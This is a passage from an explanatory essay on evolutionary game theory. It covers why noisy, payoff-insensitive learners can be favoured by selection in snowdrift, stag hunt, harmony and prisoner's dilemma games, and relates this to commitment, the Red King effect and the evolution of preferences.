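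In a snowdrift game with large β, a is roughly e^(Aβ) and 1 − b is roughly e^(Bβ), both close to zero. Spells of equilibrium become very long, so the term (1 − A + B)/(1 + a − b) outgrows the others in Δ(C) and Δ(D), and each player cooperates in about half of the rounds. The gradient is then approximately

¼ (1 − A + B) · [B·e^(Bβ) − A·e^(Aβ)] / [e^(Aβ) + e^(Bβ)].

As β grows, the exponential with the smaller loss in its exponent dominates. If B is greater than A, the gradient approaches B(1 − A + B)/4. Since B is negative and 1 − A + B is greater than 1, this limit is negative (−0.035 in the kitchen), so sensitivity stays finite. The limit isn't zero, unlike in the donation game, because rarer mistakes have larger consequences. A pair of more sensitive learners stays longer in whichever equilibrium it falls into, so more rounds depend on who gives way.

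If B is less than A, the gradient approaches −A(1 − A + B)/4, which has the same sign as 1 − A + B and so is negative only if B is less than A − 1. These are the two regions of finite sensitivity that Couto and colleagues report for snowdrift games.

The regions differ in which equilibrium a player prefers and how much the player loses by leaving it. A player who defects against a cooperator (DC) earns 1 − A, and one who cooperates with a defector (CD) earns −B. A player who deviates from DC loses −A, and one who deviates from CD loses −B.

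| Payoffs | Preferred equilibrium | Costlier equilibrium to leave | Long-run sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| B greater than A | DC | DC | Finite |
| B between A − 1 and A | DC | CD | Rises without limit |
| B less than A − 1 | CD | CD | Finite |

Payoff sensitivity stays finite when a player would lose more by leaving the equilibrium it prefers than by leaving the other one, as in the kitchen example. Couto and colleagues give the same mechanism for both regions.

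When B is less than A − 1, the lone cooperator has the better role. Suppose the office pays a bonus to whoever cleans alone, so that the lone cleaner earns 2 and the idle colleague 1.5, while two cleaners still earn 1 each (A = −0.5 and B = −2). An idle noisy learner sometimes starts cleaning too, although this lowers its payoff from 1.5 to 1. Its sharp colleague soon stops, because stopping gains it 0.5, and the noisy learner then gets the bonus. The gradient in this game reaches zero at a sensitivity of about 2.

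In the remaining strip of games, players prefer to be idle but lose little by leaving that role. The example in which a dirty kitchen is especially unpleasant (A = −0.1 and B = −0.5) is one of these games. Its gradient approaches +0.015, so the sharper learner keeps its advantage however sharp the residents become. A positive limit doesn't by itself rule out a resting point at some moderate sensitivity, since the gradient could fall below zero and then rise again. But in their numerical search, Couto and colleagues reported finite outcomes in snowdrift games only for the two regions above.

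The Max Planck Society says that "most" snowdrift games lead to a finite sensitivity, but the proportion depends on the range of payoffs considered. If A and B both lie between −1 and 0, exactly half of the combinations lead to a finite sensitivity. The proportion is higher over a wider range because the exceptions lie in a strip of fixed width.

Learners that are very sensitive to payoffs may not live long enough to reach their long-run averages. This matters less at β = 5.58, where selection settles in the kitchen example. There, a pair keeps the same roles for fewer than five rounds at a time, so the average becomes meaningful after a few dozen rounds.

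### Simulating a finite population

The theory assumes an infinite population and rare, vanishingly small mutations. Couto and colleagues also simulated the process in the kitchen game with 10,000 individuals, all starting at β = 0.

In each step of the simulation, two randomly chosen individuals compete to reproduce. Each has three encounters with other random members of the population and receives the average of the three payoffs. The researchers calculated these payoffs with the long-run formula instead of simulating each round of learning. If the two competitors have average payoffs π₁ and π₂, the first one reproduces with probability

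1 / (1 + exp(−30(π₁ − π₂)))

and the other dies. Otherwise the second reproduces and the first dies. The offspring inherits its parent's sensitivity exactly, except that with probability 0.005 it receives a value drawn uniformly from an interval of width 0.1 around the parent's.

Selection on any single mutation is weak in this design because a mutation can change sensitivity by at most 0.05. Near β = 2, where the gradient is 0.024, an increase of that size adds about 0.0012 to the payoff against residents, which raises the probability of winning a competition from 50 to about 50.9 per cent. Many favourable mutants therefore disappear by chance. Raising sensitivity from 0 to 5.58 also takes at least 112 successive mutations in one line of descent, so the simulation needs a very large number of steps.

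Sensitivity rose from zero and levelled off below 6, in line with the calculated 5.58. This agreement is useful because the simulation breaks some of the theory's assumptions. About 50 mutants arise in every 10,000 births, so the population always contains a range of sensitivities, and new variants arrive long before old ones have taken over or died out. Both methods use the same payoff formula, so their agreement does not independently test the learning model.

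## Where noise is removed, kept or split in other games

In the kitchen, a noisy learner gains because its colleague adapts to it. In other games, the coplayer may adapt differently or not at all, so selection removes the noise in some games, keeps it in others, and in some stag hunts splits the population into noisy and sharp learners.

### When a coplayer responds

By cooperating instead of defecting, a player gains A if its coplayer cooperates and −B if its coplayer defects. If the difference between these gains, A + B, is zero, a player revising its strategy has the same incentive to cooperate whatever its coplayer does. Under introspection dynamics, a learner therefore cannot influence its coplayer, so noise has no strategic use.

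Players cooperate more readily with cooperators than with defectors if A + B is positive, as in every stag hunt and in prisoner's dilemmas where B is larger than the temptation |A|. They cooperate more readily with defectors if A + B is negative, as in every snowdrift game.

The same sum appears when the payoff table is written as a formula. Let s be 1 if a player cooperates and 0 if it defects, and let t be the same for its coplayer. The player then earns

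(A + B)·s·t − B·s + (1 − A)·t.

Foster and colleagues point out that rescaling the payoffs can't remove the product s·t from a stag hunt, so their exact solution for additive games doesn't extend to it.

A response from the coplayer is necessary for noise to pay, but it isn't sufficient. The selection gradient decides, and for two players with equal sensitivities it simplifies to

G(β) = [A·a·Δ(C) − B·(1 − b)·Δ(D)] / (2Z), where Z = 2 + e^(Aβ) + e^(Bβ).

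As before, a and b are the probabilities of choosing to cooperate beside a cooperator and beside a defector, and Δ(C) and Δ(D) are the long-run values of that choice in each case. Δ(C) always exceeds Δ(D) by A + B.

### The donation game removes noise

In the donation game A = −B, so a and b are the same number, p(β) = 1/(1 + e^(βB)). A mutant with sensitivity y helps in a share p(y) of rounds, and residents with sensitivity x help in a share p(x), whoever they meet. The mutant's average payoff is therefore −B·p(y) + (1 + B)·p(x), and its invasion fitness is

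B·[p(x) − p(y)].

Since p falls as sensitivity rises, this is positive whenever the mutant is more sensitive than the residents, however large the mutation. The Max Planck Society says that sensitivity "almost always" keeps rising in situations like the donation game, but under introspection dynamics it always keeps rising in the donation game itself.

Suppose helping lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the coplayer's by 2, so that B = 1. Residents with β = 2 help 12 per cent of the time and earn 0.119 on average. A mutant with β = 5 almost never helps and earns 0.232 against them. Once its descendants have taken over, everyone earns 0.007.

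### Prisoner's dilemmas with a small temptation

Couto and colleagues find that sensitivity rises without limit in most prisoner's dilemmas, but can settle at a finite value if |A| is small compared with B. In that case, a player gains little by defecting against a cooperator but loses a lot by cooperating with a defector.

When A = −0.05 and B = 0.3, two cooperators earn 1 each, a player who defects on a cooperator earns 1.05, and that cooperator earns −0.3. A learner with β = 3.8 cooperates in 45 per cent of its revisions when its partner cooperates, but only 24 per cent when its partner defects. Cooperating is a mistake in both cases, but the learner makes it more often with a cooperator because it loses only 0.05 by doing so, compared with 0.3 with a defector. A partner who cooperates benefits from this difference, even though the learner doesn't intend to reward anyone.

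| β | Δ(C) | Δ(D) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.03 | −0.22 | +0.0044 |
| 3.8 | +0.23 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 10 | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.0018 |

At β = 3.8, cooperating with a cooperator lowers a player's payoff by 0.05 immediately but raises it by 0.23 in the long run. Cooperating with a defector lowers it by 0.3 immediately, and the coplayer's later response makes up for nearly all of that loss. A sharper learner cooperates less with both. Cooperating less with cooperators lowers its payoff, while cooperating less with defectors raises it slightly, and at β = 3.8 the two effects cancel.

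Selection around this resting point is very weak. Among residents at β = 3.8, a mutant with β = 10 loses only 0.0007 relative to the residents, and a mutant that chooses by coin toss loses less than 0.0001. In the kitchen, a mutant with β = 10 loses 0.043 at the resting point. In a finite population, chance would probably make sensitivity drift widely around 3.8.

The outcome also depends on where the population starts. As β becomes very large, Δ(C) approaches A − B and Δ(D) approaches −2B. Both are negative in a prisoner's dilemma, so the gradient is positive. Extremely sharp coplayers hardly ever cooperate, even with a cooperator, so they respond too little to make up for the cost of cooperating. In this example, the gradient turns positive again at about β = 22.4. A population that starts below that value moves towards β = 3.8, and one that starts above it becomes ever sharper.

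### Stag hunts can split the population

Everyone in a stag hunt prefers the equilibrium of mutual cooperation. Defection can still be risk-dominant, meaning that it earns more on average against a coplayer who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Against such a coplayer, cooperating earns (1 − B)/2 on average and defecting earns (1 − A)/2, so defection is risk-dominant when A is less than B.

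Two equally sharp learners end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if it is the worse one for both. The frequencies of CC, CD, DC and DD are in the ratio e^(Aβ) : 1 : 1 : e^(Bβ), so as β grows, play concentrates on CC if A is larger and on DD if B is larger. By a general result for logit-response dynamics in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011), these frequencies don't depend on how often each player revises, so a pair in which one player rarely revises would end up in the same equilibrium.

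Couto and colleagues simulated a stag hunt with 20,000 individuals, again starting at β = 0. Sensitivity rose to a singular point at 3.01, and then the population split. One group became noisier and chose its strategies mostly at random, while the other became increasingly sensitive and tended towards the best reply to its partner's strategy.

A similar game, with A = 0.2 and B = 0.6, shows why both groups do well. Two stag hunters earn 1 each, and two hare hunters earn 0. If only one player hunts stag, that player earns −0.6 and the other earns 0.8. The singular point is at β = 2.5, where residents earn 0.227. Among these residents, a mutant with β = 1.5 earns about 0.0003 more than they do, and one with β = 4 earns 0.0013 more. The residents are therefore at a minimum of invasion fitness, and selection favours mutants with either lower or higher β.

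If the sharp group becomes extremely sharp, the noisy group in this game settles at a sensitivity of about 1.6. When its members revise their choice, they hunt stag 58 per cent of the time if paired with a stag hunter and 28 per cent if paired with a hare hunter, so their choices are not completely random. The sensitivity table for such a learner and one with β = 20 has the structure of a snowdrift game.

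| | Against β = 1.6 | Against β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1.6 | 0.263 | 0.317 |
| β = 20 | 0.327 | 0.000 |

Two sharp learners hunt hare almost all the time. To reach the better equilibrium, one of them would have to hunt stag alone at a loss of 0.6, a mistake that sharp learners hardly ever make. A noisy learner makes it quite often, and a sharp partner then joins in at its next opportunity with probability 0.98, because joining raises its payoff by 0.2. This mixed pair hunts stag together in 31 per cent of rounds, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for two sharp learners.

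The noisy learner benefits from a sharp partner, who follows quickly. Two noisy learners follow each other less reliably, so in a third of rounds only one of them is hunting stag, compared with 17 per cent for the mixed pair. Sharp learners benefit when their partner makes the first move, but they earn nothing against each other, which limits their share of the population. The two groups balance when about 17 per cent of learners are sharp.

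In the stag hunt, branching requires defection to be risk-dominant. When residents are very sharp, Δ(C) and Δ(D) are both large and positive, because periods of joint stag hunting are long and bring higher payoffs than the residents usually earn. A still sharper mutant cooperates more with cooperators, an effect proportional to A, and less with defectors, an effect proportional to B. If B is larger, the loss outweighs the gain and the gradient is negative. A population starting at β = 0 must then reach a singular point as β increases, as in the snowdrift game. If A is larger, sharp learners settle on mutual cooperation without needing mistakes. Couto and colleagues found no branching in those games, and sensitivity rises without limit.

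*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) suggests another benefit of imprecision in stag hunts. It simulates two hunters who don't know the payoffs at the start and choose at random. Each then becomes more likely to repeat the action it has just played, by an amount that depends on its learning rate and on the reward that action has brought so far. With the stag worth four times as much as the hare, and 1,000 runs for each setting, the fastest learners settled on the stag in about half of the runs. When both hunters had a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 1, they settled on it in about 90 per cent, because they had time to discover what hunting together was worth before becoming fixed in a habit.

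Moderate execution errors also raised the learned probability of choosing the stag, with the best results at error rates between 0.2 and 0.3. This benefit is limited because the errors continue after the learning has finished. With an error rate of 0.3, two players who always intend to hunt stag do so together in only 49 per cent of rounds. The result for slow learning is stronger, but the benefit is to the pair. Once both players hunt stag they earn the same, so the slower learner has no advantage over its partner. Learning rates also don't evolve in the simulation, so it doesn't show whether selection would favour slow learners.

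### Harmony games with two outcomes

Couto and colleagues find a small region of harmony games in which a population starting at β = 0 stops at a finite sensitivity. This is surprising because cooperation in a harmony game is always the better choice for the individual and for the pair, so noise seems to have no use.

In a hypothetical office, everyone would rather clean the kitchen than not. Two cleaners earn 1 each, an idle player beside a cleaner earns 0.95, a lone cleaner earns 0.3, and if neither cleans, both earn 0 (A = 0.05 and B = −0.3). Cleaning gains a player 0.3 if the colleague is idle but only 0.05 if the colleague cleans. Because A + B is negative, being idle makes the colleague clean more. With a sensitivity of about 4.1, the colleague chooses to clean in 77 per cent of revisions beside an idle player and 55 per cent beside a cleaner.

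Evolution settles at that sensitivity. A mutant that always made the correct choice would always clean. Its colleagues would then clean only 55 per cent of the time, and it would earn 0.686, less than the residents' 0.704. Comparing two sensitivities shows how this harms everyone.

| | Against β = 4 | Against β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 4 | 0.702 | 0.864 |
| β = 20 | 0.696 | 0.841 |

Each player does better with the lower sensitivity, whichever sensitivity the other has, yet two players with the higher sensitivity earn more than two with the lower. Couto and colleagues describe the same structure in one of their examples. The stage game has no conflict of interest, but the choice of how precisely to learn is a prisoner's dilemma.

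Noise is no longer an advantage among very sharp residents, because they clean nearly all the time anyway and a player gains little by idling to make them clean more. Here the gradient turns positive again at about β = 51.3, where a revising player cleans with probability 0.93 even if its colleague is cleaning. Populations that start above this threshold become ever sharper and approach the full payoff of 1, while those that start below it settle at β = 4.1. Every harmony game that Couto and colleagues found to have a finite resting point also has such a threshold.

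A population that starts from coin-tossing would not cross the threshold, because selection pushes it back long before it gets there, but nothing would push a population already above 51.3 back down. Two populations with identical payoffs could therefore learn with very different precision purely because of their history.

### What evolution does to average payoffs

In the kitchen example, selection leaves a population worse off than it started. The following table compares average payoffs in this and the other examples.

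| Game | A | B | Everyone tosses coins | Where selection leads from there | Everyone extremely sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | −1 | 1 | 0.50 | falls towards 0 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with small temptation | −0.05 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Snowdrift game (kitchen) | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Stag hunt | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.23, then 0.27 after the split | 0 |
| Harmony game | 0.05 | −0.3 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 1 |

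In the prisoner's dilemma with a small temptation, the population keeps some of its cooperation because selection stops raising sensitivity. Selection also stops raising sensitivity in the snowdrift and harmony games, but there it leaves everyone worse off than in a population of extremely sensitive learners. In all three games, noise persists because an individual would lose by becoming more sensitive, whether or not the noise benefits others.

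The example simulations of Couto and colleagues show similar trends. In their prisoner's dilemma, average payoffs fall throughout. In their stag hunt, payoffs fall at first and later rise again, as in the kitchen. Couto and colleagues describe the split in the stag hunt as good for individuals and for the population. In the stag hunt with A = 0.2 and B = 0.6, the split recovers more than half of the earlier loss, but average payoffs remain below those of the initial coin-tossers.

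### Repeated games and the value of the future

Couto and colleagues also sketch what happens when learners choose between two strategies for a whole repeated game, always-defect and tit-for-tat, rather than between single actions. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the coplayer's previous action. With only these two strategies, changing how much players discount the future is enough to make sensitivity rise without limit, settle at a finite value, or split.

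This can be worked out for a donation game in which helping costs 1 and gives the coplayer 3. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. Two tit-for-tat players help each other throughout and gain 2 per round. When tit-for-tat meets always-defect, it helps once and then stops, so the exchange of 3 for 1 happens only in the opening round. That round counts for 1 − δ of the whole. Scaling the payoffs so that mutual tit-for-tat is worth 1 gives

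A = 1.5δ − 0.5 and B = 0.5 − 0.5δ.

Their sum is δ. If the future has no weight, the game is the ordinary donation game and the coplayer doesn't respond. The more weight the future has, the more a learner's choice of strategy affects which strategy its coplayer prefers.

| δ | A | B | Type of game | What happens to sensitivity from β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.375 | Prisoner's dilemma | Rises without limit |
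| 0.3 | −0.05 | 0.35 | Prisoner's dilemma with small temptation | Settles near 3.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Stag hunt, always-defect risk-dominant | Rises to about 2.6, then the population splits |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Stag hunt, tit-for-tat risk-dominant | Rises without limit |

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when δ exceeds one third, and tit-for-tat becomes risk-dominant when δ exceeds one half. Noise therefore survives only for intermediate values of δ. Selection favours ever sharper learners at both δ = 0.25 and δ = 0.6. At 0.25 they nearly always defect and earn close to nothing, whereas at 0.6 they nearly always use tit-for-tat and earn close to the maximum.

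## Imprecise and slow learning as commitment

The noisy learner in the kitchen does better because its colleague ends up doing more of the cleaning. Economists have long studied a more deliberate way to get the same result, called commitment, which means being bound to a course of action in a way that changes others' best choice. Couto and colleagues describe ineffective learning as a commitment device and compare it to a biological effect in which the slower-evolving of two species gains the advantage. The comparison is helpful, but slow learning and noisy learning work differently and are advantageous in different games.

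### Chicken and the order of moves

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses face, and if neither does, they crash. Chicken is a snowdrift game in which swerving corresponds to cooperating, so each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other one swerves. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window and the other sees it, the other's best reply is to swerve, because the first driver no longer can. Giving up an option can thus help a player by changing what the other player does. Schelling (1960) built a theory of bargaining on such cases in *The Strategy of Conflict*.

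A player who commits in this way has in effect moved first. In the kitchen example, a colleague who moved first would leave the mess. The other would then clean, to get 0.1 rather than 0, and the first mover would get 1.5.

Moving first helps both players in a stag hunt, because a hunter who has visibly set out for the stag makes it safe for the other to follow. It makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, where the second player defects whatever the first does. More generally, a first mover can play its action from the equilibrium it prefers, and if the other player has only one best reply to that action, the first mover gets at least that equilibrium's payoff.

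This argument fails in games where every equilibrium requires the players to be unpredictable. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) uses such a game to represent hosts and parasites. Each side has two options, and one side earns 1 when their choices match while the other earns 1 when they differ. Players who choose at random average 0.5 each, but a player who has to move first gets nothing. Commitment therefore helps when the players share an interest in avoiding some outcomes, but hurts when one player's gain is always the other's loss.

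### The Red King effect

Biologists used to expect fast evolution to be an advantage whenever two species evolve in response to each other, which they called the Red Queen effect. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) argued that the opposite can hold in mutualisms, which are relationships that benefit both species. They found that the slower species is likely to get the larger share of the surplus the relationship produces. In their words, slow evolution "effectively ties the hands of a species", which allows it to commit to threats.

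Their model has two very large populations, one for each species. Individuals are either generous or selfish and meet members of the other species. Two generous partners get 1.5 each. If only one is generous, it gets 1 and the selfish partner gets 2. Two selfish partners get nothing. This is a snowdrift game played between two separate populations, so one whole species can become generous while the other becomes selfish.

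Let x be the share of generous individuals in species 1 and y the share in species 2. A generous member of species 1 earns 1 − 1.5y more than a selfish one. Under the replicator equation, which makes a strategy's growth proportional to its payoff advantage, the shares change at the rates

dx/dt = r₁·x(1 − x)(1 − 1.5y)

dy/dt = r₂·y(1 − y)(1 − 1.5x),

where r₁ and r₂ are the speeds at which the two species evolve. Generosity spreads in one species if fewer than two thirds of the other species are generous, and declines if more are. Apart from exceptional starting points, the process ends with one species entirely generous and the other entirely selfish. The starting points that lead to a given outcome form its basin of attraction. If the species are equally fast, the two basins are the same size.

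The effect of speed depends on where the populations start.

- If both shares are below two thirds, generosity rises in both species. The faster species passes two thirds first, and generosity then declines in the slower species, which ends up selfish and earns 2.
- If both shares are above two thirds, generosity falls in both. The faster species drops below two thirds first, so the slower one ends up generous.
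- If one share is above two thirds and the other is below it, the species that starts out more generous ends up entirely generous, whatever the speeds.

If all starting combinations of x and y are equally likely, the first case covers 4/9 of them and the second only 1/9. A species that evolves extremely slowly would win in all of the first case and half of the third, or two thirds of all starting points. Its expected payoff would be 1.67, against 1.33 for the faster species.

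In the first case, each species would prefer the other to become generous, so the one that holds out longer wins. In the second, each does better by abandoning generosity first, so speed is an advantage. A companion article with the same title adds that population structure increases the slower species' advantage.

Unlike payoff sensitivity, evolutionary rate is shared by a whole species. Bergstrom didn't expect selection to favour slow evolution itself, according to the University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002). The model shows which species benefits from an existing difference in speed. An individual that reproduced or mutated more slowly than the rest of its species would hardly change how the other species evolves, so it would gain no special benefit.

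Group size can also create differences in learning speed. Bruner (2019) describes a cultural version of the effect, in which members of a larger group respond more slowly to the behaviour of a smaller one. If a minority makes up one tenth of a population and people meet at random, nine tenths of a minority member's encounters are with the majority, while only one tenth of a majority member's encounters are with the minority. The minority therefore learns to accommodate the majority before the majority has learned much about the minority.

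### When the faster side wins

The slower species had the advantage in that example because the threshold was at two thirds. If the threshold were below one half, more starting points would lie in the region where the first species to abandon generosity wins. This can happen with only two players. Veller and colleagues report that Bergstrom and Lachmann's result reverses if two generous partners earn less than 1 each and the other payoffs stay the same.

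The advantage of being slow also depends on the number of players. Gokhale and Traulsen (2012), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, studied groups in which one generous individual is enough to produce a benefit of 2 for everyone, and the generous members share a cost of 1. With two players, this is the game above. With 20 players, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.063, because any one individual's generosity is usually unnecessary in a large group. When they made one species eight times slower than the other, most starting points favoured the slower species in the two-player game and the faster species in the 20-player game. The advantage of being slow is easily lost, since even three players lower the threshold to 0.44.

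Rewards for generosity can restore the slower species' advantage. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, started with a multiplayer game in which the faster species did better, then added a collective reward that grows with the number of cooperators. As the reward increased, the threshold rose above one half and the advantage moved to the slower species. A reward equal for both species never moved the advantage from the slower species to the faster one.

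Unequal rewards or unequal numbers of partners could shift the advantage towards either the slower- or the faster-evolving species. Gao and colleagues found that a slowly evolving host dominates when it deals with many symbionts that each have only one host, as a fig does with its wasps. When each symbiont also has many hosts, as with the fungi that colonise plant roots, the faster-evolving symbionts dominate. When both species evolve at the same speed, the species with fewer participants gets more, and so does the one with the smaller reward, because its members have more reason to freeload.

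All of these comparisons measure an advantage by basin area, which treats every starting point as equally likely, though in real mutualisms they probably aren't. If two species begin with hardly any generous individuals, both are below even a threshold of 0.063, and the slower species benefits in the 20-player game too. Basin area may therefore understate the advantage of slowness in new mutualisms and overstate it in old ones that a disturbance has shifted towards too much generosity.

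### A slow host as the first mover

In the models so far, symbionts adapt to the host population as a whole. *A Slowly Evolving Host Moves First in Symbiotic Interactions* (Damore and Gore, 2011) instead models each host as having its own subpopulation of symbionts, like the bacteria in an animal's gut. If the symbionts evolve much faster than the hosts, they have time to adapt to their own host. The long-run distribution of behaviours is then the same as in a sequential game in which the host moves first.

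Suppose hosts and symbionts play the kitchen game. A host that cleans ends up with idle symbionts and earns 0.1, while a host that stays idle earns 1.5 because its symbionts end up cleaning. Selection among hosts favors the higher payoff, so hosts evolve to stay idle, regardless of the game's threshold of one sixth. If the symbionts instead mixed freely among all hosts, the threshold would matter, and a very slow host species would get its preferred outcome from only one sixth of starting points.

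Damore and Gore found that the equivalence is robust to changes in the parameters and extends to multiplayer games and games with continuous strategies. It also holds when moving first is harmful. A slow host does well in mutualisms but is at a disadvantage in antagonistic relationships, because its parasites adapt to whatever defence it has.

*Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) applies the same model to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, focusing on extortion strategies. An extortioner cooperates just often enough to guarantee that its gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of its coplayer's. Suppose helping lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the coplayer's by 3, and the extortioner's gain is twice its coplayer's. Against a coplayer who always cooperates, the extortioner helps in five rounds out of seven, earning 2.29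 per round to the coplayer's 1.14. The coplayer can't do better, because full cooperation is always a best reply to extortion.

In a single large population, extortioners meet each other more often as they spread, and two extortioners earn nothing when they meet. When hosts and symbionts form separate populations, extortioners in one meet only members of the other. But an extortioner whose partner always cooperates could earn 3 by never helping. If hosts adapted quickly, they would stop helping, their symbionts would stop cooperating, and both sides would lose.

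In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, hosts and symbionts that evolved at similar speeds could not extort each other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they gained at first, but the hosts later adopted extortion and forced them to cooperate. Slow evolution thus commits a host to demanding an unequal share for long enough that its symbionts adapt, and to not taking even more as soon as they have.

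### Slow learners and noisy learners

A slow learner rarely changes its strategy, while a noisy one may change it often but with little regard to payoffs. Slow and noisy learning are equivalent in the replicator equation, because halving every response to a payoff difference has the same effect as halving the speed of learning, but the two differ once individual learners make mistakes.

The table below compares three players in the kitchen. The slow player has the same sensitivity as the sharp one but gets a tenth as many opportunities to revise. The first three columns give the probability of each change per normal opportunity, and the last gives the long-run payoff against a sharp colleague with β = 16.

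| Player | Stops when cleaning alone | Starts when nobody cleans | Stops when both clean | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp (β = 16) | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.727 |
| Slow (β = 16) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.727 |
| Noisy (β = 5) | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.882 |

Under introspection dynamics, slowness does not affect the long-run payoff here, because two equally sensitive players reach the same long-run frequencies however often each revises. When nobody is cleaning, the slow player benefits because its colleague is ten times as likely to revise first. But if the slow player ends up cleaning, it also takes ten times as long to reconsider, and over many rounds the two effects cancel exactly. The noisy player, by contrast, readily stops cleaning and usually stays idle when its colleague cleans.

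Slowness can still matter over a short life. The slow colleague gets the better role first in about 91 per cent of cases if both begin idle, but the fast one does if both begin by cleaning. The outcome in the Red King model depends on the starting point in the same way. Veller and colleagues found a similar difference between short and long periods in finite populations. In mutualisms with rare mutations, generation time had no long-run effect on who did better, while weaker selection, the counterpart of a lower β, had the strongest effect.

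Slow learning and noisy learning help in different snowdrift games. A slow species has the larger basin when the threshold is above one half, which requires B to be less than A. Noise helps in the kitchen game because B is greater than A. In the example where a dirty kitchen is especially unpleasant (A = −0.1 and B = −0.5), the threshold is five sixths and a slow species would have a large advantage, but the noisy learner earned less than the sharp one. The Red King effect is therefore a useful analogy for noisy learning but not an explanation of it.

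Slow and noisy learners both adjust less to their partners than their partners adjust to them. In the kitchen, we can measure a player's responsiveness by how much more likely it is to clean, when it revises, if its colleague is idle than if its colleague is cleaning. The difference is 0.83 for β = 16 and 0.28 for β = 2. A slow player responds as strongly as a sharp one (0.83) when it revises, but a fast partner has usually adjusted by then. In both cases, the more responsive partner makes most of the concessions as long as neither player can do better than to concede.

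Low responsiveness isn't enough by itself. A player who tosses a coin doesn't respond at all, but it still cleans half of the time and earns only 0.612 against a sharp colleague. A player committed to never cleaning would earn 1.25 against that colleague, far more than the 0.88 that a noisy player can earn at β = 5. Noise is a weak form of commitment, and it may survive partly because offspring in the main model inherit only β, which rules out stronger forms. At the resting point of 5.58, where residents earn 0.631, a mutant that never cleaned would earn 0.954 and could easily invade. Such mutants would limit their own spread, because two of them together would leave the kitchen dirty and earn nothing.

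### Does the other player have to know?

If a driver in a game of chicken throws away the steering wheel at night and the other driver doesn't see it, they crash. Commitment seems to work only if others can detect it, and nobody in the kitchen can see how sensitive a colleague is to payoffs. Economists have studied this problem most closely for preferences, using the indirect evolutionary approach, in which inherited preferences guide behaviour but material payoffs determine fitness.

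Güth and Kliemt developed this approach with games of trust. One player decides whether to entrust something to another, who can then honour that trust or cheat. People whose conscience makes cheating unpleasant give up what they could gain by cheating. But if others can recognise people with a conscience, they trust them and avoid everyone else, and the gains from being trusted make up for the loss. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* applies the same framework to altruism and spite, which can be selected because other players know about these preferences and respond to them.

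Without that knowledge, the advantage usually disappears. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, showed that selection in large populations favours people who maximise their own material payoff if preferences are unobservable. A mutant with unusual preferences loses material payoff by acting on them, while everyone else keeps responding to the average member of the population.

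*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) studies the cases in between, using a model in which players observe an opponent's preferences always, never, or with some probability. A stable outcome has to be efficient if observation is perfect, and has to be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs if there is no observation. For outcomes in which players don't randomise, these results also hold approximately when observation is nearly perfect or nearly absent. The one exception is that even a very small chance of observation can destabilise an inefficient equilibrium that would be stable without it.

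Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Fair Allocations*, found that a preference for punishing unfair offers can evolve in small populations, even when encounters are anonymous and never repeated. In a small group, one more punisher noticeably changes the mix of people others expect to meet, so the punisher gets part of the benefit without being identified. This effect vanishes as the group grows.

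The populations in the theory of noisy learning are infinite and sensitivities are invisible, so these results would lead us to expect noise to disappear. It survives because each pair plays many rounds. A colleague in the kitchen reacts to whether the floor is clean, and how often it is clean depends on the other player's sensitivity. If y is the share of rounds in which the colleague with β = 16 cleans, and x is the share in which its partner does, then in the long run

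y ≈ 0.83(1 − x).

For every ten rounds in which the partner stops cleaning, the colleague takes over about eight. The colleague doesn't need to know what β is, or even that learners differ, because its own learning takes the place of observation.

Most of the noisy player's advantage develops within ten rounds. Suppose a noisy player with β = 2 and a sharp player with β = 16 begin with randomly chosen actions, so that their expected payoffs are equal. By the fifth round, the noisy player's expected payoff is 0.07 higher, which is two thirds of the long-run gap. By the tenth round, the gap is above nine tenths of its long-run size.

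But the reply to the objection works only under two conditions. Partners have to meet repeatedly, since a coplayer can't adapt during a single encounter. They also have to learn separately about each partner, or deal with only one partner at a time. If an office worker formed one cleaning habit for all colleagues, a single noisy mutant would hardly affect it, and noise would only hurt the mutant. The same difference separates Damore and Gore's hosts, whose symbionts adapt to each host individually, from hosts that share one pool of symbionts.

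### Noisy responders in the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game separates the benefit that noise brings to a group from the benefit it brings to an individual. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Since even a small amount is better than nothing, a perfectly rational responder accepts any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this offers almost nothing. In experiments, proposers often offer much more, and responders often reject small offers.

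*Learning to Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) argues that noisy learning can explain this behaviour. It models large populations of proposers and responders whose learning includes a small, constant amount of noise. Responders are likely to be noisier because they lose little by turning down a small offer, whereas a proposer who misjudges an offer can lose most of the money. Noisier responders can still receive a substantial share even after a very long time.

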